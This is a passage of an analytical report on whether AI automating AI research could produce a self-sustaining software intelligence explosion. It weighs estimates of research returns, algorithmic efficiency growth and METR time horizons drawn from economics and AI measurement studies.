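The model becomes recursive if the apples make the robot taller. Each generation of robots picks every apple within its reach, and the total harvest determines how high the next generation can reach. Progress continues without people if the apples just above the robots' reach are dense enough. If picking another 1 percent of the apples lets the next generation reach a further 1.2 percent, the gains grow. If it lets them reach only a further 0.8 percent, the gains shrink, and an initial gain of 1 percent adds up to 5 percent. The tree may also have a gap partway up, where robots stall until people have picked enough high apples to lift them past it.

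In the recursive version of their model, Cunningham and Shetty assume that robots are always plentiful. Cheaper AI labour then makes no difference, because the existing robots already pick every apple they can reach, and progress depends entirely on breadth. This assumption leaves out the feedback through efficiency that drives the models of fully automated research, as well as any shortage of compute for running agents or testing their ideas. The model also ignores the help AI gives human researchers and the new low apples that may grow after a human discovery. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference suggests that much more AI labour was still worth buying in 2026, although new models with a longer reach also came out during those months.

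### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence more sceptically. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he uses the loop model and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The calibration gives almost the same range if AI makes staff two to four times as productive and staff account for a third of research. Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

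A different calculation supports the view that the loop is weak. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one point on the index is equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. If a developer divides its budget well, the effect of AI labour on research effort is proportional to the share of the budget spent on it. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI at the top of that range, while even the whole budget would fall just short at the bottom. But Cunningham and colleagues caution that the estimates combine separate studies of older models, and no developer publishes the spending share.

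Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration is harder to defend. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new type of AI, so its finding did not establish that AI was speeding up research. METR's November assessment, however, attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, at least at one company.

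Naam (2026) has since made a stronger argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. In real work at OpenAI, the tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time are 33 times shorter than index scores suggest. At Google, they are 41 times shorter. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October. If real research ability is rising more slowly than the index, each point on the index adds less to research effort than benchmark results suggest. METR's finding that the pace has doubled has the same weakness, because it applies to well-specified tasks.

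The main reply to the sceptics is that the effect today may be much larger than the average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true uplift were only twofold, each would have added 9 percent, which is below it.

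Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and reads METR's assessment as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be fully improving itself within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. This makes a stronger loop plausible, but a single doubling of the pace isn't enough to establish how quickly the loop is strengthening. We also can't tell from an estimate of the loop's total strength whether efficiency and breadth would each pass Tadepalli's separate tests.

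Developers could measure u much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure how much extra capability adds to research productivity, and ask companies to publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and inference. A company could, for instance, give some research teams an older model and others a newer one. At the threshold, a gap of four points on the index should make total research effort about 85 percent higher for the teams with the newer model, a difference large enough for a fairly small trial to detect.

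## How fast ideas get harder to find

Whether the feedback loop sustains itself depends as much on returns to research, r = λ/β, as on how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 in their calibration, but estimates for different technologies range from about 0.3 to 5. Nearly all of these estimates come from periods when human researchers did the work.

The best-known attempt to measure idea difficulty is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). The economists divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. In Romer's model this number stays constant, while in Jones's model it falls as technology advances. To count researchers, the economists divided research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker. As Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the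 Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, this method counts money spent on equipment as researchers too.

One of Bloom and colleagues' main cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doublings kept that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each one took 18 times as much research as at the start, so research productivity had fallen by about 94 percent. They found similar declines in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole, and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked.

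But r can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find. Over those 43 years, research on chips doubled about four times and chip density doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. A technology with an r that high would accelerate easily if it also did its own research, though r for labour alone was probably lower, because more researchers without more equipment would have achieved less. Ideas also got harder to find in the American economy as a whole, where each doubling of research brought far less progress. Productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.2 percent, so r was only 0.27.

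### How solid is the evidence?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to the same American productivity data and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But when they tested whether the number of researchers had affected productivity at all, they could not rule out that it had no effect (p = 0.13). They conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American productivity growth must believe it for other reasons. Such reasons exist, since it would be strange if research did nothing for technology, but they don't determine the value of r.

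The estimates also depend on the choice of data. Bloom and colleagues left out many of the technologies they examined, often because they could not match the research to the result. For example, they left out the falling price of light because it came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up the research behind all of these. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who found that the results change when research is measured in other reasonable ways, especially for Moore's law.

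Teresa Fort and colleagues question whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to the Economic Innovation Group, they studied more than four decades of research spending, patents and growth at American firms. They found that firms now get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that those ideas still help them grow. They attribute slower growth to trends that affect all firms alike, perhaps including an ageing population or the slower spread of new methods between companies. If they are right, the low r for the whole economy partly reflects those trends and overstates how hard ideas are to find.

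This patent evidence is weaker if firms have started to file patents for smaller ideas. Moore's law is a better test of idea difficulty than any count of patents because counting transistors avoids that problem.

### More products instead of harder ideas

"Second-wave" endogenous growth models offer another explanation for why research effort has multiplied without faster growth. In these models, a larger population develops more products, so the number of researchers working on each one stays the same. Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers and 10 products. If it later has 2,000 researchers and 20 products, each product still has 100 researchers and improves as fast as before. Growth doesn't speed up, even though ideas are no harder to find.

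Moore's law seems to refute this, because chips are a single product and still needed 18 times the research to keep improving at the same pace. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the economist Philip Trammell discusses a reply by Aghion and others (2025). Each product may get harder to improve while the economy as a whole does not, because entrepreneurs can replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Studies of individual products therefore can't settle the dispute.

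Trammell found a different problem with second-wave models. They imply that spreading researchers over ever more products slows growth, so an economy could grow faster by dropping most products and concentrating its researchers on the rest. In nearly all of these models, larger quantities of the remaining products could make up for the lost variety. Taken literally, the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in almost no time if it shrank its product range fast enough. This is hard to believe, because any country or large firm could have tried something like it.

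Trammell sees two ways to keep the second-wave explanation, and they lead to opposite forecasts for automated research. One is to assume that a product can improve only so fast, however many researchers work on it. After full automation, robots would build more robots at an ever faster rate, so growth would still speed up without limit, but perhaps slowly. The other is to assume that the economy has wasted most of its research on needless variety. Automated researchers could then bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago.

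If Jones is right that ideas get harder to find, sufficient automation leads to the accelerating growth found in the earlier models. Trammell thinks this growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher, and considers massive waste a much less plausible explanation than a limit on the speed of progress.

The dispute also affects how we should read the records of AI companies. A company that expands from one chatbot to a range of products for coding, video and search needs more staff even if its core research hasn't become harder. If we attribute all of its hiring to ideas getting harder to find, we underestimate r.

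### Estimating returns for software

For software, the simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If the compute needed for a task halves three times while research input doubles twice, r is 1.5. This estimate is exact only on a balanced growth path.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input can give a very poor estimate of r, as computer chess shows. The open-source chess program Stockfish has improved through frequent updates, and its developers test changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in speed, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling, and measured research input by the number of tests completed per day. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's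 equation to 255 separate measurements, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83.

The two results differ because the simple ratio treats the average growth rate as permanent, but Stockfish was not on a balanced path. At the fitted values, λg_R − βg_A is about −0.17, so the growth rate of efficiency should have been falling by roughly 17 percent a year.

Nobody has such detailed records for AI research. For most other fields of software, researchers have only an average rate of improvement over several years, which is too little data to fit the equation directly. Erdil and colleagues therefore started by assuming a 90 percent probability that r was between 0.03 and 37, then narrowed that range using each field's average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing in it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended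 this Bayesian method to language models.

| Field | Source | Research input | Method | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests per day | Equation fitted to 255 measurements | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Published authors | Bayesian, one average growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Published authors | Bayesian, one average growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
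| Logic (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Published authors | Bayesian, one average growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Published authors | Bayesian, one average growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | Bayesian, one average growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | Bayesian, one average growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

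Tadepalli calculated the interval for chess from the standard error of 0.15 that Erdil and colleagues reported.

Most of the central estimates are above one, but five of the seven intervals include values below one. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers (programs that solve logical problems), also has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues took the rate of progress from a statement in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and combined it with Moore's law to get a doubling time of two years.

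The Bayesian estimates could also contain the same error as the simple ratio for chess. For computer vision, the Bayesian median is 1.44 and the simple ratio is 1.45, because a single average rate doesn't show whether progress was slowing down. An error as large as the one for chess would reduce the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.65. If AI progress was speeding up, the estimate is too low. Ho and Whitfill think this is possible, since reasoning models may have sped it up.

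### What counts as research input?

Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of research labour. They miss much of the work of people who train models but don't publish, and they depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. For instance, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a neural network and draw heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language leaves this work out, but counting all papers on computer vision as well would include many that never helped language models.

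How a field's boundary is drawn matters most when the field is young. The count for computer vision included only authors who also worked on deep learning, which was still a small field in 2012. Their number probably grew much faster than the research that contributed to progress, which would make the estimate of r too low.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on a single company. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by 1.3. Compute made up about two thirds of research spending. If a one percent increase in compute raises research effort by two thirds of a percent, total research input grew by

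0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

log points a year. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1 over the same period, so r comes out at 0.96, half of what the same researchers found for language models by counting papers.

Tadepalli counts only staff as research input because the two-condition model leaves out experiment compute. Averaging the figures for OpenAI and for the leading laboratories combined gives staff growth of 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92, by this figure gives an r of 1.07.

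The choice of denominator can reverse this result. Including experiment compute lowers r to 0.80. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, whose number has grown by only about 23 percent a year, would raise it to 4.4. The broader count makes sense to the extent that leading companies build on outside research, as they often do. But outside ideas may be less useful to them, because a method that works on a small model may not work at the largest scale.

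Headcounts can also mismeasure research effort in other ways. A company that more than doubles its staff every year may not be able to keep hiring people as good as the first ones. If so, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher. AI assistance lowers r by making research effort grow faster than headcount. If it doubled researchers' productivity between late 2022 and mid-2026, it added about 0.2 log points a year to research effort, and Tadepalli's r falls to about 0.87.

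The periods don't match either. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but the main estimate of inference efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. Even if the periods matched, the ratio could still be wrong, because efficiency gains lag behind research.

If compute is a research input and stays fixed while AI labour grows, labour's one third share is the only part of research effort that can increase. Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates of r would then all fall by two thirds, to below one. The result depends at least as much on how far other inputs can make up for scarce compute as on how fast ideas get harder to find.

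### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than its parts

Data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio λ/β, and real growth is often close to steady. In the American productivity data, research input and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data contain only as much information about the separate values of λ and β as three years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

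Their estimates of the separate parameters have large standard errors, with β at 5.4 ± 2.5 and λ at 1.3 ± 0.8. But if we assume that more research does at least some good, r is 0.25 ± 0.06. In chess, the amount of testing followed efficiency much less closely, so the same method could estimate λ and β separately. The evidence that research input had an effect was also much stronger (p = 0.004), though some of the association could come from people doing more testing when progress looked promising.

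The separate values of λ and β are almost unknown for AI. For computer vision, the 90 percent intervals run from 0.3 to 6 for λ and from 0.2 to 4 for β. The central estimate of λ, 1.4, is above the usual ceiling of one, and Ho and Whitfill regard such values as unrealistic. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey that pools many economic estimates and suggests that duplication is fairly strong, so λ should be clearly below one.

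The separate values of λ and β still matter for forecasts. The speed of any acceleration depends on λ − β, and the size of the initial jump depends on λ. With the value of λ for chess, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only 15 times as fast.

To separate the two, researchers need changes in effort that progress itself did not cause. A company could randomly assign research teams larger or smaller budgets and measure how much faster the teams with larger budgets find improvements. Ho and Whitfill propose such an experiment with compute budgets, mainly to find out how much a shortage of compute slows research. They also suggest testing how much of the measured progress comes from better training data, since automated researchers might find data harder to improve than algorithms.

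### Progress while compute was growing

All the estimates for AI come from years when researchers' compute grew rapidly. In a software intelligence explosion, compute is assumed to stay fixed, and Chan and colleagues warn that this difference probably makes the historical estimates of r too high.

Part of the problem is that some improvements help much more at large scale. The transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. Its measured benefit therefore grew as companies bought more chips, even though the design stayed the same.

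More compute may also have kept ideas from getting harder to find. Davidson suggests that each new scale of hardware gave researchers a new supply of easy discoveries, because nobody had tried to develop algorithms for it. With fixed compute, this supply would run out and β would be higher than in the past. Adding experiment compute to research input doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for the extra experiments but not for the new ideas that a larger scale makes possible.

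Nobody knows the size of this bias, but even a moderate one could change the conclusion. If a third of the measured efficiency gains depended on growing compute, Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall from 1.26 to 0.84 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 1.26 for language models.

Correcting for other omissions would raise estimates of r. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the first stage of training, so they leave out improvements in later training and in the tools that models use. Correcting only for growing compute would therefore probably go too far, but there is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

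### Limits to how much research can happen at once

Even a value of r that is accurate for the past might not apply to automated research, because nobody has tested Jones's equation on a workforce that multiplies within months.

The equation also puts no limit on how much researchers can achieve by working in parallel, so with enough of them it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. Duplication slows this but doesn't prevent it, since even at a λ of 0.5 a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast. In reality, some experiments can't start until others have finished, and each takes time to run.

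Trammell studies this problem in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). In a version of the model that Ho and Whitfill describe, research effort and the current level of technology are complements. As research effort grows, existing technology increasingly limits the pace of progress, and eventually more researchers add almost nothing.

Past data can't reveal such a limit. Suppose, for example, that each improvement takes 100 days, of which 99 are work that more researchers could share and one is an experiment that nobody can shorten. With a thousand times as many researchers, the shared work takes about two and a half hours. The whole improvement then takes 1.1 days, so progress is 91 times as fast instead of 1,000 times. But today the experiment takes up only one percent of the total time, which is too little for any study of past growth rates to detect.

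According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, researchers using the usual model can infer from historical growth rates whether the feedback loop will explode. Limits to parallel research add another unknown, so an r above one no longer guarantees an explosion. If the experiment in the example always takes a day, progress can never exceed 100 times its current speed, however many researchers there are. If better software also shortens the experiment, progress can keep accelerating, though more slowly than r alone implies. Ho and Whitfill point out that adding this limit makes the model more realistic but also harder to estimate. Neither computer chess nor today's AI companies have ever had anywhere near enough researchers to reach the limit.

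## How fast AI becomes more efficient

Any error in measuring how fast efficiency grows directly affects estimates of returns to research (r), and the published measurements differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, lists estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by between threefold and 60-fold a year. Over two years, the reduction would be 9-fold at the low end and 3,600-fold at the high end.

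### Cheaper to run or cheaper to train

The size of an AI research workforce depends on inference efficiency, because the same chips can run more automated researchers when each one needs less compute. More efficient training only frees some chips, which the developer can move to inference once.

Most estimates nonetheless measure training efficiency, because researchers can often work out how much compute a published model took to train, but companies disclose little about how much compute their models use to run. Training gains partly carry over to inference. At Davidson and Houlden's estimated conversion rate, a 2.7-fold annual gain in training efficiency would raise inference efficiency 1.6-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

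In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat the two kinds of efficiency as separate stocks that feed each other. More capable models find ways to make inference cheaper, and cheaper inference supplies more AI labour for research on training. This loop adds to the main one, so progress could sustain itself even if the main loop were too weak to sustain it alone. But they cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent.

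### The cost of reaching a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues come closest to measuring inference efficiency. They collected the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied that price by the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model processed on a test, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

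The main figure for efficiency comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the chips. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. A test of competition mathematics gave nearly the same result, 3.28-fold.

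The hardware correction may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year. But according to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30 percent a year, which lowers costs by only 23 percent. Using 23 percent would raise the estimate to about 3.5-fold.

The choice of models matters far more. The 3.22-fold estimate rests on only 35 price points, and several can belong to one model whose price changed. It also leaves out every model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. With all 72 price points for open models, the estimate is 0.85-fold, which means the cost of a given score rose slightly. Some filter makes sense, because a developer would use the best model for each job, not an average one. But this filter builds part of the decline into the data, since a later model is included only if it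 improves on each earlier one in score or price.

Energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on prices. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Saad-Falcon and others that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, after controlling for hardware. They treat this as similar to their own result of about threefold a year. But if the 3.1-fold gain took two years, the annual gain was 1.8-fold, about half their rate in log points.

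### Why prices fall faster than efficiency rises

Some price declines are much larger. Tadepalli cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed capability, depending on the test and the score. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. These figures describe what customers pay, which can fall for reasons other than better software.

On the mathematics test, the cost of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models on the price frontier. For open models alone it fell 4.7-fold, or 3.3-fold after the hardware correction. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between the all-model and open-model figures, a factor of 2.5, to companies accepting lower profit margins as competition grew. On the science test that gap is only a factor of 1.2, so the effect of pricing varies too much to apply a standard correction to price trends.

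The price per token can also be misleading. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens per answer, the cost of an answer only halves. This often happens with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Even without new ideas, developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute in training. They can train a small model on far more data than its size would normally justify, or train it on a larger model's answers (distillation). According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute by about a factor of ten.

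This problem also affects the 3.22-fold figure, because Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress. If developers quadrupled the training compute for their small models every year and used all the extra compute to make them cheaper to run, inference costs would fall twofold to fourfold a year, which could account for the whole measured trend. Much of the extra compute probably goes into making models better instead, but nobody has measured how much. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep improving efficiency this way.

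The rate also depends on the level of ability. The cost of reaching the highest band of scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. The faster rate may be more relevant to research, which needs advanced abilities. Yet the cost of running the best model on the same tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. A developer that always uses its newest model for research therefore gets better AI researchers, but not necessarily more of them.

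### Training efficiency before and after 2025

The standard estimate of past efficiency gains in language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency improves 2.7-fold each year.

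The method counts as algorithmic progress any improvement that compute and data do not explain. If developers with better algorithms also tended to use more compute, the two effects are hard to separate. A correction for this problem by Parker Whitfill suggests that the total gain may be a tenth of the estimated 22,000-fold, which would still mean that efficiency doubled every year.

Progress in image classification looks similar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that compute requirements halved every nine months, an estimate from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. The 2023 paper also cites an older study in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019. That works out to a halving about every 15 months.

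All these results predate reasoning models, and newer estimates are mostly higher. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all stages of AI development combined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. In February 2026, Ho estimated tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of improvement, some of which require more compute for inference. By one estimate, the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. This shift counts as a large gain in a measure of total progress, but reasoning models get better results by using more compute on every question, so the same chips produce fewer answers. Ho's tenfold figure is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of inference efficiency, even if it better describes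 recent AI progress.

A narrower measure shows no such jump. Cunningham and colleagues say that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times more efficient to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. This is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the historical rate.

### How much progress depended on growing compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these gains to particular inventions. They trained historical and modern designs on the same data and compared how much compute each needed to make equally good predictions.

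Most inventions made little difference. Reversing four later improvements to the transformer one at a time suggested that together they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.4. Reversing all four at once showed a reduction by a factor of only 1.3.

The transformer itself mattered much more, but its benefit grew with scale. In the smallest comparison, the LSTM, the older design it replaced, needed about 6 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same accuracy. At a higher accuracy, which took the transformer roughly 30 times as much compute as in the smallest comparison, the LSTM needed 26 times as much as the transformer.

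In these experiments, a model's prediction error falls with training compute, C, as

error = 1.9 + a C^(−p)

Here 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid, and a is a constant for each design. The exponent p is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, the transformer's advantage is proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

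where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the largest training runs of 2023 and account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. About 2,700-fold comes from two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Dividing 6,930 by 2,700 leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything that helps equally at any scale, or only 9 percent a year over 11 years.

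The extrapolation is very uncertain because those training runs were many thousands of times larger than the experiments. A 2026 revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, although the part that doesn't depend on scale stays at about 2.6-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured small-scale results held fixed.

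The 2.6-fold remainder also omits some improvements, including better training data. The inventions that Gundlach and colleagues examined account for all but a factor of 3.2 of Ho's 22,000-fold total. If that factor came entirely from improvements that work at any scale, the 2.6-fold remainder would rise to about 8-fold, or 21 percent a year.

The measured rate also depends on the design researchers choose for comparison. If a developer trains the same modern design every year and only adds compute, the design's efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against a standard transformer.

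If compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. In that case, automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms that developers lacked the chips to use.

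But they also suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods because compute was growing. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips in two years has little reason to look for methods that work best on the chips it has now. If its compute were fixed, it would look for those methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. AI could then keep improving quickly with fixed compute, but only if research shifted toward such methods.

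This reply is plausible, but nobody knows how productive such research would be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of large-scale methods as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress. It adds that the same finding could count for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

Another, simpler reason to think 9 percent a year is too low for a developer with fixed compute is that it excludes the transformer's entire benefit. A developer who invented the transformer while owning a large, fixed stock of chips would still have gained its full advantage at that scale and missed only the part that came from later growth in compute. The GPT-2 comparison also suggests that 9 percent is too low. Training to its fixed target became about 2.5 times as efficient every year, even though the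 transformer already existed in 2019.

### Combining the estimates

Tadepalli combines four of these measurements into a single rate:

| Measurement | Period | Gain per year | Log points per year | Interval for yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cost at a fixed science score, net of hardware | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.22-fold | 1.17 | 1.54–6.75 (90%) | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute for language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 1/6 |
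| Training compute for image classification | About 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.4–8.0 (95%) | 1/6 |
| Retrained designs, gains independent of scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | Not reported | 1/6 |

The weighted average is

1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 ≈ 0.92

log points a year, so efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and doubles every nine months.

Giving half the weight to the inference estimate is reasonable because it is the only one of the four that measures what the model needs. Relying on it alone would be rash, since it covers only 19 months and a small number of models. The training estimates cover much longer periods and do not depend on prices, but they are old, and one is for image classification, which may have little to do with how fast language models become cheaper to run.

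The last row is harder to justify because it counts only the progress in language models that doesn't depend on scale, whereas the rows above it also include gains that do. Using the retraining study's full 6,930-fold gain would change 0.09 to 0.80.

| Choice of weights | Log points per year | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 2.2-fold |
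| Inference estimate alone | 1.17 | 3.2-fold |
| Three training estimates alone | 0.67 | 1.9-fold |
| Tadepalli's weights, with the full retraining gain | 1.04 | 2.8-fold |

Research staff grew by about 0.86 log points a year, so these seemingly modest differences are enough to move the efficiency returns across the threshold.

Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for the pooled rate runs from 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. This is probably too narrow, because its width averages the uncertainty within each source and ignores how far apart the four central estimates are. One of the four, the retraining result, lies far below the interval, and Ho's newer tenfold estimate, at 2.3 log points, lies above it. If the retraining result measures the same thing as the other three, Tadepalli should allow some chance that efficiency takes nearly eight years to double. Otherwise,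 he should leave it out of the average.

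## How fast AI takes over more research tasks

Outsiders can estimate efficiency from prices and published models, but they have almost no comparable data on the breadth of automation. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research or a record of which ones AI can do. Most of the evidence is inside AI companies, whose reporting Chan and colleagues describe as incomplete and uneven.

The figures that companies publish often measure something other than the share of research tasks AI has taken over. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But code is only one product of research, and people may still have decided what most of that code should do.

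Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, comes closer to measuring breadth. The company's staff sorted its model development work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Between March and August 2026, the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

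However, Anthropic published only totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether the other 74 percent is a few activities that AI can't do at all or a small human contribution to nearly everything. The total also leaves out tasks that AI could do alone but staff still supervise closely, so it may be lower than α.

Tadepalli could not use the catalogue without those details, so he uses METR's time horizon, a public measure, to estimate how fast breadth grows.

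### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks. Of these, 157 involve software, machine learning, cybersecurity or general reasoning, five are larger research-engineering problems, and 66 are small software actions that take a person less than a minute.

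METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks in the same computing environment as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and earn a bonus for finishing fastest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an estimate by someone who knows the task if no attempt succeeded. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

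By this measure, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 failed about half the tasks of that length, and the hours are how long a person would need, not how long the AI took, so the figure doesn't mean that it could replace a researcher for an afternoon.

METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days. Tadepalli uses the faster rate, which is 1.93 log points a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. It estimates a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, it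 would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in early 2028.

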